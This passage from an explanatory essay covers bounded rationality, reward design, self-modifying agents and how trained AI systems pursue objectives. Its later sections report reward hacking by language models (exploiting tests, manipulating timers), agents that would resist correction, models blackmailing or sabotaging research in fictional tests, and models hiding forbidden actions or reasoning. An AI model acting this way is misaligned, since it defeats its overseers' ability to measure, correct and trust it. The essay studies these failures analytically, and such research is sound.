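| Quick rule only | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Medium rule only | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Slow rule only | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

In the fourth row, for example, the sorter finishes the quick rule after 2 seconds and the medium rule after 7. The next letter has a 50 per cent chance of arriving between these times and a 30 per cent chance of arriving later. Adding the slow rule at the end would change nothing, since it would finish after 14 seconds.

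No program that uses these rules scores more than 0.25, so a sorter that scores 0.25 is bounded-optimal. A perfectly rational sorter could apply the slow rule instantly and would score at least 0.7. An engineer who compared her sorter with that ideal might conclude it was badly designed and install the slow rule, which would make it worse. If she knew that every letter would take exactly ten seconds to arrive, the slow rule would be the right choice, because the best program would then be the most accurate rule that finishes in time.

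In this small example, running two rules in sequence is no better than running the medium rule alone. A sequence did help in a larger simulation, in which Russell and Subramanian chose among 40 neural networks with different running times. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7 per cent on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the letters arrived less regularly, because the sorter could use an early, rough answer when the next letter came too soon.

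### Who finds the best program?

Finding the best program may be as hard as finding the best action. Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, makes this objection using speed chess, where choosing the program that plays best on a given computer can be as intractable as working out the ideal strategy for a player with no limits. The designer, who also has limits, now has to do the calculation instead of the machine. Tash raises a similar difficulty for satisficing, since somebody has to choose the aspiration level, and this may be no easier than the original decision.

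Russell and Subramanian accept that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when there are many programs to choose from, so they offer a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, for some fixed number *k*, the program does at least as well on a machine *k* times faster as any other program does on the original machine. This must hold in every environment above some level of complexity, judged by the program's worst result. The standard borrows from the analysis of algorithms, which looks at how quickly running time grows with the size of the problem and ignores constant factors. Such a program is "basically along the right lines" and needs only better hardware, though the standard is not very demanding if *k* is enormous.

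Under the weaker standard, a designer can build a program without knowing when the deadline will come. The designer finds the best program for a deadline of one second, then for two, four, eight and so on, and combines them into one program that runs them in turn. With the three recognition rules, the sorter would do nothing for the one-second deadline, run the quick rule for the two-second and four-second deadlines, and run the slow rule for the eight-second one. On a machine four times faster, it would have an answer from the quick rule after half a second and one from the slow rule after 2.75 seconds. The best program on the original machine needs 2 seconds to finish the quick rule and 7 to finish the medium one. So whenever the next letter arrives, the combined program on the faster machine has an answer at least as good as that of the best program on the original machine.

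Tash instead concludes from his objection that rationality is a relation between an agent and its designer. The agent is just an algorithm running at a certain speed, and it may not make choices in any ordinary sense. Calling it rational means judging, from outside, that the designer could not have done better with another available algorithm. Judging in the same way whether the designer spent her own time well requires another outside observer, who brings their own assumptions. On this account, neither the agent nor the designer can certify their own rationality.

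This weakens the objection. A designer can spend months choosing a program that will have only seconds to act. She can use two sorters' scores to say which is better, but not that either is optimal. The same relation explains why Conitzer's two identical cars looked irrational when judged individually but sensible when judged as a manufacturer's design.

A higher level within the agent can take over the designer's job of deciding which calculations the lower level should perform. Tash takes an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which an agent must bet on which of two pairs of five-digit binary numbers has the larger product. The agent can do the multiplication or guess. The higher level compares the effort of multiplying with the likely loss from a wrong guess, but it leaves out the effort of making this comparison.

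Ortega and colleagues argue that this difficulty is general. Suppose an agent finds it too hard to maximise U, so it instead maximises U′ = U − C, where C is a penalty for the effort of evaluating each option. But maximising U′ perfectly is the same kind of problem as before, so the agent should also subtract a penalty for that effort, and so on without end. Agents can still save effort by reasoning about their own reasoning, but this cannot define rationality for an agent with limits.

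### A price on leaving the default

Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress by supposing that the agent never calculates the cost of its deliberation. It starts with a default policy, which gives the probability that it would take each action without thinking, and it searches for something better until it has to stop. An outside observer can then describe the result as a compromise between utility and the effort of moving away from the default. If Q(*x*) is the default probability of an action and P(*x*) its probability after deliberation, the agent behaves as if it chose P to maximise

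Σ P(*x*) × U(*x*) − (1/α) × Σ P(*x*) × log(P(*x*) / Q(*x*))

The first sum is ordinary expected utility. The second sum measures how far P is from Q, and is zero when they are the same. The number 1/α is the price, in units of utility, of one unit of this distance. The solution is

P(*x*) = Q(*x*) × exp(α × U(*x*)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. When every action has the same default probability, this is the noisy-choice model with α in place of β.

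Suppose the warehouse robot learned its habits in a building where pallets usually blocked the short aisle, so by default it takes the long aisle nine times in ten. In its present building the short aisle yields 8.4 parcels on average and the long aisle 7. With α equal to 1 per parcel, the short aisle gets a weight of 0.1 × exp(8.4) and the long aisle a weight of 0.9 × exp(7). The robot therefore takes the short aisle 31 per cent of the time. The table compares this with two alternatives.

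| How often it takes the short aisle | Expected parcels | Cost of leaving the default | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent, as by default | 7.140 | 0 | 7.140 |
| 31 per cent | 7.435 | 0.168 | 7.267 |
| Always | 8.400 | 2.303 | 6.097 |

As α rises, deliberation is penalised less and the robot takes the short aisle more often, 65 per cent of the time when α is 2 and 99 per cent when α is 5. As with β, the robot approaches perfect rationality as α increases without limit. When α is zero, it never departs from its default.

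A simple search procedure produces exactly these probabilities. The robot draws an aisle at random from its default policy. It always accepts the short aisle, but accepts the long one with probability exp(−1.4), or about 25 per cent, and otherwise draws again. It needs about three draws on average. The number of draws depends on how much of the default policy's probability falls on good options, not on how many options there are, so the same procedure works for a robot with a million routes. Ortega and colleagues compare such problems to finding a long straw in a huge, disordered pile. Measuring every straw would take too long, so picking straws at random until one is long enough makes sense.

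The model also predicts which mistakes an agent will make. A robot with the opposite habit would make far fewer mistakes in this building, although its deliberation would be no better. The default policy can handle near-duplicates too. If a modeller gives the ten paraphrases in Pitis's example a combined default probability of one half, adding more paraphrases will make no difference. But the model represents all of an agent's limits with a single number, α, so it can't distinguish a robot that runs out of memory from one that runs out of time, even though they may fail in quite different ways.

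### A foraging agent that did better with a different reward

A defender of perfect rationality could accept all this and reply that the ideal still gives the designer the right objective to write down, even if the machine falls short of it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this idea in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* by asking whether a designer who knows exactly what she wants should give her agent the same goal.

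The agent was a simulated bird in a grid of three rows and three columns. Walls separated the rows, making each a corridor with a dead end on the right. A worm sat at the end of one corridor. When the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the obvious reward was 1 for eating a worm and 0 for everything else.

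The bird could see the whole grid, and it learned from experience what its actions did. It planned a fixed number of steps ahead and chose the action with the highest predicted reward. From the worst position, it needed to look eight steps ahead to predict eating the worm. If it looked only three steps ahead and the worm was further away, every action had a predicted reward of zero, so it moved at random.

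Sorg and colleagues then added a second reward for taking an action the bird had not recently taken in its present square. An action last taken there *c* steps ago earned 1 − 1/*c*, which is 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred. They searched for the best balance between the two rewards at every planning depth from zero to nine, measuring success only by the number of worms eaten. They ran each version for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials.

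The new reward made no difference to a bird that did not plan, since it moved at random whatever its reward. It also made no difference to a bird that planned eight or more steps ahead, because the designer's reward already led to the best possible behaviour. Between these extremes, the bird ate considerably more worms with the new reward. In some cases it did at least as well as a bird with the designer's reward that could plan two steps further ahead. The bonus for novelty made it search the corridors systematically until it came within range of a worm.

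In a second experiment, the bird could plan ahead without limit, but it could see a worm only in its own square and could not remember which corridors it had searched. The differences were much larger.

| Bird | Worms eaten in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | About 2 |
| Moves at random | About 1,200 |
| Rewarded for eating and for novelty | About 14,900 |
| Keeps track of where it has searched | About 23,060 |

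The bird did far worse than one that moved at random when it had the designer's exact objective and unlimited planning but a poor model of its world. The best reward weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating. Someone who inferred the bird's goal from its behaviour might well conclude that it cared more about exploring than about eating worms.

The right change to the reward depends on what the agent can't do. In another grid, the bird's sensor couldn't tell two squares apart in a dark room. With the designer's reward, the bird kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting to come out sometimes on the other. Sorg and colleagues gave it a penalty for being in places where its predictions were often wrong and a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. It learned to walk around the room and ate more than six times as many worms as it had with the designer's reward,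 nearly as many as the best bird that avoided the room.

Sorg and colleagues built these grids to expose particular limits, so designers cannot use the size of the gains to predict results elsewhere. They also tested a standard problem that others had devised, in which a program must swing a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. The program used a simplified description of the arm's position and speed. A reward for height helped at every level of detail except the coarsest.

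*(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a survey of the field, also finds that irrational behaviour by artificial agents can be optimal in certain scenarios. In the foraging experiment, the intended objective was simple enough for the designer to specify exactly, but it was the wrong reward to give any bird with a moderate limit. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a reward that differs from the designer's objective.

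The designer has to solve another optimisation problem to find the better reward. Sorg and colleagues did so by simulating many candidates, and a follow-up paper, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, introduced a method for adjusting the reward gradually while the agent runs. A designer who changes the reward also has to keep measuring the result she originally wanted. If the bird gained the ability to look eight steps ahead, a large bonus for novelty could distract it.

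### Agents that can rewrite themselves

A very capable agent might be able to change its own program. Omohundro expected such an agent to remove its irrationalities while protecting its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions still pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examined when this argument works.

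They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives the maximum score to everything. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future:

- If it judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then, it will type the command, since its future self will be perfectly satisfied.
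- If it ignores the effect of a change on its later behaviour, it will be indifferent to the command and may damage itself by accident.
- If it foresees the effect and judges the result by its present utility function, it will leave the command alone, because its future self would stop trying to win.

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent of the last kind can safely have unlimited power to rewrite itself. If its first policy is optimal, every policy it switches to will also act optimally by the original standard. They warn that such an agent would also resist its designers' attempts to correct a wrongly specified utility function.

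The proof assumes that the agent maximises perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent that comes within a small amount ε of the best expected utility. Like most agents in reinforcement learning, it discounts the future, so that a reward one step later is worth only γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. The agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step, so the most that its future can ever be worth is 1/(1 − γ). They proved that if it can rewrite itself, the expected value it loses from step *t* onwards can be as large as about

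min(ε / γ^(*t*−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

Suppose γ is 0.9, which makes the maximum value 10, and ε is 0.01, a thousandth of this maximum. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and the full 10 at step 67, by which point the agent could be worthless.

Discounting explains why. If a change makes the agent useless from step 67 onwards, the loss as valued at the first step is only 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or 0.0096, which is within the agent's margin of error. An agent that cannot rewrite itself keeps its original policy, so in this model its errors stay within ε at every step, but one that can rewrite itself may mistakenly choose a worse successor.

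Imperfect knowledge is much less dangerous here. Tětek and colleagues also considered perfect maximisers with slightly wrong information. With the same discount factor, an agent whose utility function was off by up to 0.01 at each step could lose at most 0.2, and one whose predictions were off by up to one percentage point could lose about 1.7. Neither loss grows with time, because the agent never makes a change that looks bad given its nearly correct knowledge.

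These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would decline like this. They assume that the agent can change anything about itself at any time and that nobody corrects it. If the designer cares as little about the distant future as the agent does, the total loss by her own standard is only ε. The danger arises when she introduced discounting to make the calculation manageable but wants the agent to work well for years. Under these conditions, the proof for perfectly rational agents doesn't extend to nearly perfect ones, and self-modification won't necessarily make an agent more rational, as Omohundro expected it would.

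### When a near miss is good enough

People who use the ideal model can reasonably reply that an approximation is often close enough. Cepheus misses optimal poker play by a thousandth of a big blind per game, and nobody thinks this makes the proof of optimal strategy useless. Parkes and Wellman asked only for machines that come close enough to the ideal for the theory to be useful.

Russell and Subramanian's own work supports this reply for the mail sorter. Suppose that engineers train the sorter's rules from examples, so that each rule's accuracy is within ε of the best possible and the sorter's estimate of that accuracy is off by at most *e*. The sorter's expected score is then within ε + 2*e* of the bounded-optimal score. With rules that are one percentage point below the best and estimates that are off by half a point, it loses at most two points. The loss stays small because the score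 is an average over letters and a mistake on one letter doesn't affect the next, whereas each mistake by a self-modifying agent can change everything that follows.

How smoothly results improve with effort also matters. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million policies and found diminishing returns, so an agent that stopped searching early lost little. Falling short did more harm in the foraging grid, where a bird that could see almost as far as the worm learned no more about which way to go than one that could see nothing.

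Computing limits, even generous ones, can also change what other agents do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. When two perfectly rational players play it for a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to betray each other throughout. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players with limited memory. If each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. An economist who assumed unlimited players could therefore miss the cooperative outcome.

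A claim that an agent is nearly rational should therefore specify the tasks it covers. *General agents contain world models* defines a bounded agent by two numbers, a failure rate relative to the best possible agent and the maximum goal depth for which that rate holds. Suppose the warehouse robot has a failure rate of 5 per cent for goals with up to ten stages. If a perfect robot would achieve such a goal 80 per cent of the time, this one will do so at least 76 per cent of the time. The definition guarantees no minimum success rate for goals with more than ten stages.

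## The case that training does not install the specified objective

A failure rate is measured against a goal, and so far that goal has mostly been the one the designer wrote down. This is reasonable for a program like Walverine, whose programmers wrote its calculations. But developers now train most AI systems by writing a scoring rule and running a procedure that adjusts a neural network until it scores well. Several AI safety researchers argue that the resulting network may not be pursuing the score at all. If so, a designer who knows the specified objective exactly can still be wrong about what the agent will do.

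### What reward does to a network

A neural network uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a camera image into an output such as a choice of aisle. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure lets the network act, records the reward, and changes the parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In the simplest methods, known as policy gradients, each parameter θ changes by

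Δθ = η × R × ∂ log P(*a*) / ∂θ

where η is a small step size, R is the reward, and the last term measures how much a rise in θ would raise the log-probability of the action *a* that the network has just taken. The reward affects only the size and direction of each change. The network need not represent it, and after training nobody needs to calculate it.

The warehouse robot could come to follow blue tape in this way. Suppose it gets two readings for each aisle. One is 2 if the aisle has blue tape and 0 if not. The other is 1 if the aisle looks like the faster one and 0 if not. The robot multiplies each reading by a parameter, adds the results to get a score for the aisle, and uses the scores to choose an aisle by the noisy-choice formula with β equal to 1. Both parameters start at zero. During training the tape always marks the faster aisle, and the tape reading is twice as large as the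 speed reading, so every update changes the tape parameter by twice as much as the speed parameter. Suppose the tape parameter is 2 and the speed parameter is 1 when training ends.

| Situation | Score of the taped aisle | Score of the other aisle | How often the robot follows the tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, with tape on the faster aisle | 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 | 0 | 99 per cent |
| Later, with tape on the slower aisle | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 95 per cent |

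The robot follows the tape only because its camera registered tape more strongly. She can see what went wrong because there are only two parameters, but a modern network has billions, and nobody can work out its goal by inspecting them.

Pretraining a language model reduces a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on examples of good conversations and apply reinforcement learning. Training uses loss, like reward, to select parameters, and a model that predicts text well need not have predicting text as its goal.

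### High scores for the wrong work

Suppose the robot earns a point whenever a parcel passes a scanner at the loading bay, and it learns to carry one parcel back and forth past the scanner. This is reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score by exploiting a gap between the specified objective and the intended one. The manager didn't want this behaviour, but anyone who assumed that the robot would maximise its score could have predicted it. The tape-following robot also fails to do what the manager wants, but it earns few points, so assuming that it maximises its score leads to poor predictions of its behaviour.

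The score therefore helps a designer tell the two failures apart. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction. An agent with a misspecified reward behaves in an unintended way and scores highly. In the other failure, which the paper calls goal misgeneralisation, the agent remains competent in new conditions but scores poorly because it is pursuing a different goal.

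Reward hacking is common enough in language models that researchers have built tests for it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes cases found by the evaluation organisation METR in which leading models exploited visible tests, used cached answers or manipulated the timer measuring them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models on multi-step tasks with tools such as code and files. DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 per cent, while R1-Zero, a version of it with further reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9 per cent. *EvalSafetyGap* treats this difference as suggestive evidence about one family of models, not as a general trend.

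We would expect a rise from score-maximising agents, but the level is harder to interpret. A perfect maximiser would use every profitable loophole it knew about, but a low exploit rate could mean either that a model declined to cheat or that it never noticed the chance. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers report whether a model could inspect the scoring code, and whether it behaves the same way once they close the loophole. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) addresses the related problem of detecting cheating by planting known loopholes in text-based games, so that a program can check whether a model has used one.

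*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used small text-based worlds with two scores, one that the model could observe and a hidden one that measured what the designer wanted. Leading models often did well on the observed score and badly on the hidden one, without any training on these tasks. Reinforcement learning did not fix this in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because they quickly settled on a strategy that earned reward before they found the safe one. In a world that tested whether an agent would let itself be interrupted, some models earned a high hidden score only because they had misunderstood the situation. A designer who looked only at the results would have concluded that they had the right objective.

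### Objectives that training finds

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument that a network could acquire an objective of its own. The paper distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. A bottle cap is optimised to keep water in a bottle, because a person searched for a design that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs and picks those that score well on an objective it represents.

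Training is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches through possible parameters. The best network it can find may also be an optimiser, because planning is a good way to solve many tasks. The designers wrote the objective that training uses to choose between networks. Such a network also has its own objective for choosing between plans, which nobody wrote. Training only ensures that pursuing the network's objective gives good results on the designers' objective in the situations that came up in training.

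Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the program may reliably go to the red objects instead. They compare this with human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who care about other things, so that some choose not to have children.

If this argument is right, we can still model the agent as rational, but with a different utility function from the one specified. A network that searches for plans should keep pursuing its learned objective quite consistently in new conditions, because it computes its behaviour from that objective.

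But the argument doesn't establish how often networks become optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues said that the conditions for this were very poorly understood, and that most organisms, such as plants, just follow rules of thumb that evolution selected. They assumed that a network which searches will have a coherent objective, but admitted that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one. The tape-following robot shows that search isn't necessary for the kind of failure they describe, since the robot compares two sums without planning anything. If a network is a collection of rules of thumb, observers can still assign it an objective, but that objective may be no more informative than the one that Grace's twitching creature maximises.

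### The agent that ran past the coin

When Hubinger and colleagues wrote, the evidence was mostly thought experiments. Langosco and colleagues produced the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, the most famous of them in a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places.

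The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Modelling the agent as rational with the specified objective would have predicted a detour to the coin. The objective "move right" predicted the behaviour much better, but not perfectly, because the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

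Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was aiming for the end wall. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went straight through. The critic, a separate part of the system, had learned to estimate future reward, and training had used those estimates to improve the agent's choices. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin. One training run with one specified objective, reaching the coin, had therefore produced two components that had learned different, incorrect versions of that objective.

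Other games gave similar results. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests with keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it collected far more than it could use. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such substitute goals when they are easier to detect or more common than the real goal.

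These agents did not behave randomly when they failed, and Langosco and colleagues propose a way to measure how goal-directed such behaviour is. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule for reacting to what it sees. In constructed examples on a grid, a path that led reliably to the wrong square had a 99.99 per cent probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, the same as a path to the right square. A path that wandered until it hit a memorised route scored under 7 per cent.

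More varied training largely solved the problem in CoinRun. Moving the coin to a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to pursue them everywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned the right goal after it kept training on levels with coins in other places, although it received no information about rewards there. The researchers could remove the ambiguity easily because they knew what it was, but a designer who doesn't know that two features always occur together in training won't think to separate them.

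### Whether a trained agent pursues reward itself

An agent might also learn to pursue reward itself, rather than coins or parcels. A warehouse robot that did so would tamper with its reward signal and deliver nothing if it could. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that people should not expect training to produce such agents by default. He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward. In his example, it would choose the reward for eating pizza over the pizza.

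Turner's reason is that policy gradients strengthen whatever computations led to reward. A robot that earned points while looking for parcels becomes better at looking for parcels, but the update rule does not itself make it want points. To learn to pursue points, it would have to start acting on the idea of points before other habits took over. Turner also thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as a utility function, because it shapes the agent rather than ranking outcomes for it.

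Critics replied that this describes only some agents. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the pseudonymous writer gwern, who argued that reward is the target for many kinds of reinforcement learning algorithms. For example, Sorg and colleagues' foraging bird predicted the reward of each plan and picked the plan with the highest. Turner later added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. Langosco and colleagues used one of these methods for CoinRun, and their results fit his argument well.

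Turner argues in a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, that reward hacking does not count against his view. A model that passes a test by writing the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way of doing what the test measures, but this doesn't show that it would choose reward over everything else. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in far fewer than 1 per cent of trials. Some readers doubted that there is a natural line between gaming a test and seeking reward, and Turner accepts that different motives can produce identical behaviour.

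He has also become less confident about language models. Their training text discusses reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen an idea they already have, and it includes many stories in which clever AIs pursue reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers several motives that could result. One agent might care about the reward that training would assign to its current action. Another might want to be the model developers select and use, even if this sometimes meant giving up reward. Both could behave the same way in training, but if developers rejected any model that cheated, the second would have a reason to stop cheating even where cheating would earn more reward. Knowing that an agent is "trying to score well" is therefore not enough to predict what it will do.

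### A character instead of a utility function

Many researchers who work on language models think it is more useful to ask what character the model is playing than to look for one objective, specified or learned, as all these accounts do. Pretraining teaches a model to continue texts by and about all sorts of people, and later training makes a helpful assistant the character it usually plays. Anthropic's *persona selection model* takes this view. It starts from the observation that assistants behave in strikingly human ways. Claude, for example, told staff that it would deliver snacks in person wearing a navy blazer. Such behaviour seems to be the default rather than something developers have to instil.

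One can write the account as a sum over the characters that a model might play:

P(action | prompt) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(action | character, prompt)

Suppose a model plays a careful assistant 90 per cent of the time and a ruthless machine from a thriller the other 10 per cent. The assistant would blackmail someone in 1 per cent of cases and the machine in 60 per cent, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60 = 6.9 per cent. If a change of wording raises the chance of the thriller character to 40 per cent, the overall rate rises to 24.6 per cent, although the characters and the stakes are the same.

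The accounts make different predictions about what happens when somebody alters the prompt or the environment.

| Change | Agent that maximises the specified score | Agent with one fixed learned goal | Model that plays a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt gives the AI another name | No change | No change | May behave quite differently |
| The prompt reads like the start of a thriller | No change unless the scoring differs | No change unless it affects the goal | Moves towards how AIs behave in thrillers |
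| A landmark no longer marks the reward | Goes to the reward | Goes to the landmark, if that was its goal | Depends on how the character understands the task |

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional test in which it could sabotage cancer research. The model was much more likely to do harm when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name other than Claude. The researchers think the model treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story, and that the other name weakened its association with the character its developers had trained. Even the later Claude Opus 4.5 answered questions about its own beliefs differently from questions about Claude's beliefs.

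Someone could save the utility account by letting the utility function depend on the name, but the account would then fit any result and so predict nothing. The character account risks the same fault, because an observer can always invent a character after the fact. Kutasov and colleagues tested it more fairly, by checking its prediction that if a model behaves badly because it absorbed stories about bad AIs, stories about good ones should reduce its misconduct. They trained a model on fiction in which an AI behaves well, without targeting blackmail or the other temptations in their tests, and its rate of misconduct fell. A larger set of stories and documents about the character they wanted cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

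The characters may not be stable. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) calls their traits highly fluid and cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned into "Sydney", declared love for users and threatened them with blackmail. Even where a character does apply, it predicts less than a utility function would. If we know that an assistant is conscientious, we can predict that it probably won't steal the parcels, but not which aisle it will take.

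### Which lessons carry over

If training selects a character, developers need to know which examples will change the whole character and which will change only its behaviour in similar situations. Kutasov and colleagues studied this by giving Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training and measuring how often it did harm in three fictional dilemmas, in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

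| Further training | Average rate of harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22 per cent |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations | 15 per cent |
| Similar examples with more reasoning about ethics | About 3 per cent |
| A larger set of those examples | About 1 per cent |
| Examples of good advice to people facing dilemmas | About 1 per cent |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to match Anthropic's principles | 19 per cent |

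Training on the examples in the second row barely worked, although every example shows the right choice in a situation very like the test. Training on advice worked far better, even though the user faces the dilemma in those examples and the AI only comments on it. It also used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of temptations. The model trained on advice did best on a broader, automated check for bad behaviour, while training on the temptations brought little improvement.

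Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right can teach more than demonstrating it. This fits the CoinRun pattern, since an AI that declines a bribe in a thousand similar stories might have learned honesty or just to recognise that kind of story. They admit they cannot fully explain why their methods work. In the last row of the table, the same kind of advice in a rougher form hardly helped, so the subject matter of the examples was not enough.

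The benefits of the documents and stories persisted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they would persist if the later training rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its reward in tasks that encourage hacking.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, give perhaps the most direct evidence that a specified objective doesn't determine what a model learns. Before the usual fine-tuning, they trained models on documents about the values their developers intended. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values depending on those documents, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the fine-tuning data and loss function alone.

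People at Anthropic differ in emphasis about how well alignment is going. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) thought most language models at the time were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's assessment is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some training carries over but whose own first attempt mostly did not.

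Finding out which objective or character drove a model's behaviour in a given case is also getting harder. Investigators have often relied on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so his team is working on ways to examine the network's internal activity directly.

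## Do language models choose as if they had a utility function?

If a language model plays characters, and changing the wording of a prompt can change the character, no single utility function may fit everything the model does. Researchers can test this without knowing what the function would be by asking the model many related questions and checking whether its answers contradict one another.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains which contradictions to look for. Nobody can observe the complete ranking that Savage's theorem requires, so Andrews uses later theorems about finite sets of answers. Each theorem gives a test that the answers pass if and only if some set of probabilities, some utility function, or both would explain them. If a model passes, no further test of the same answers can show that it is irrational in the relevant sense.

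### A set of bets that always loses

A Dutch book is a set of bets on which somebody is certain to lose, like the apple ticket in Yudkowsky's example. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for Dutch books against forecasts of the next day's return on a stock. They measured returns in standard deviations of the stock's recent daily returns. In one unusually incoherent case, a model gave these probabilities:

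- a fall of less than one standard deviation: 40.00 per cent
- a rise of less than one standard deviation: 38.33 per cent
- a move of less than one standard deviation in either direction: 81.67 per cent

The first two probabilities should add up to the third (counting no change as a rise), but they total only 78.33 per cent. Suppose the model will buy or sell tickets at these odds, and each ticket pays $100 if its event happens. A trader could then buy the first two tickets from the model for $78.33 and sell it the third for $81.67.

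| What the stock does | Trader collects on the first two tickets | Trader pays out on the third | Trader's overall profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fall | $100 | $100 | $3.34 |
| Small rise | $100 | $100 | $3.34 |
| Large move | 0 | 0 | $3.34 |

The trader could make the profit as large as she liked by making the bets larger, so Andrews and Sarkar divide it by the total stake. Here the stake is three $100 tickets, and the guaranteed profit is about 1.1 cents per dollar. In general, their measure of incoherence is

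L = max over bets *b* of [ min over outcomes *s* of Σ *b*ᵢ × (*E*ᵢ(*s*) − *p*ᵢ) ], with Σ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

where *p*ᵢ is the stated probability of event *i*, *b*ᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and *E*ᵢ(*s*) is 1 if the event happens in outcome *s* and 0 if it doesn't. L is also the smallest correction that would make the forecasts coherent. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 1.1 percentage points and lowering the third by the same amount removes the contradiction.

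The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that L is zero if and only if some probability distribution fits all the forecasts. The test doesn't use what the stock did next, so it measures consistency, not accuracy. For example, a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150 per cent would pass.

Many Dutch books exploit simpler mistakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests for three: giving the same event different probabilities when its description changes, rating an event likelier than a broader one that includes it, and giving a complete set of alternatives probabilities that don't add up to 1.

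### Purchases that no utility function explains

The second test looks at purchases. Suppose a shopping program has $12 a week to spend on coffee and tea.

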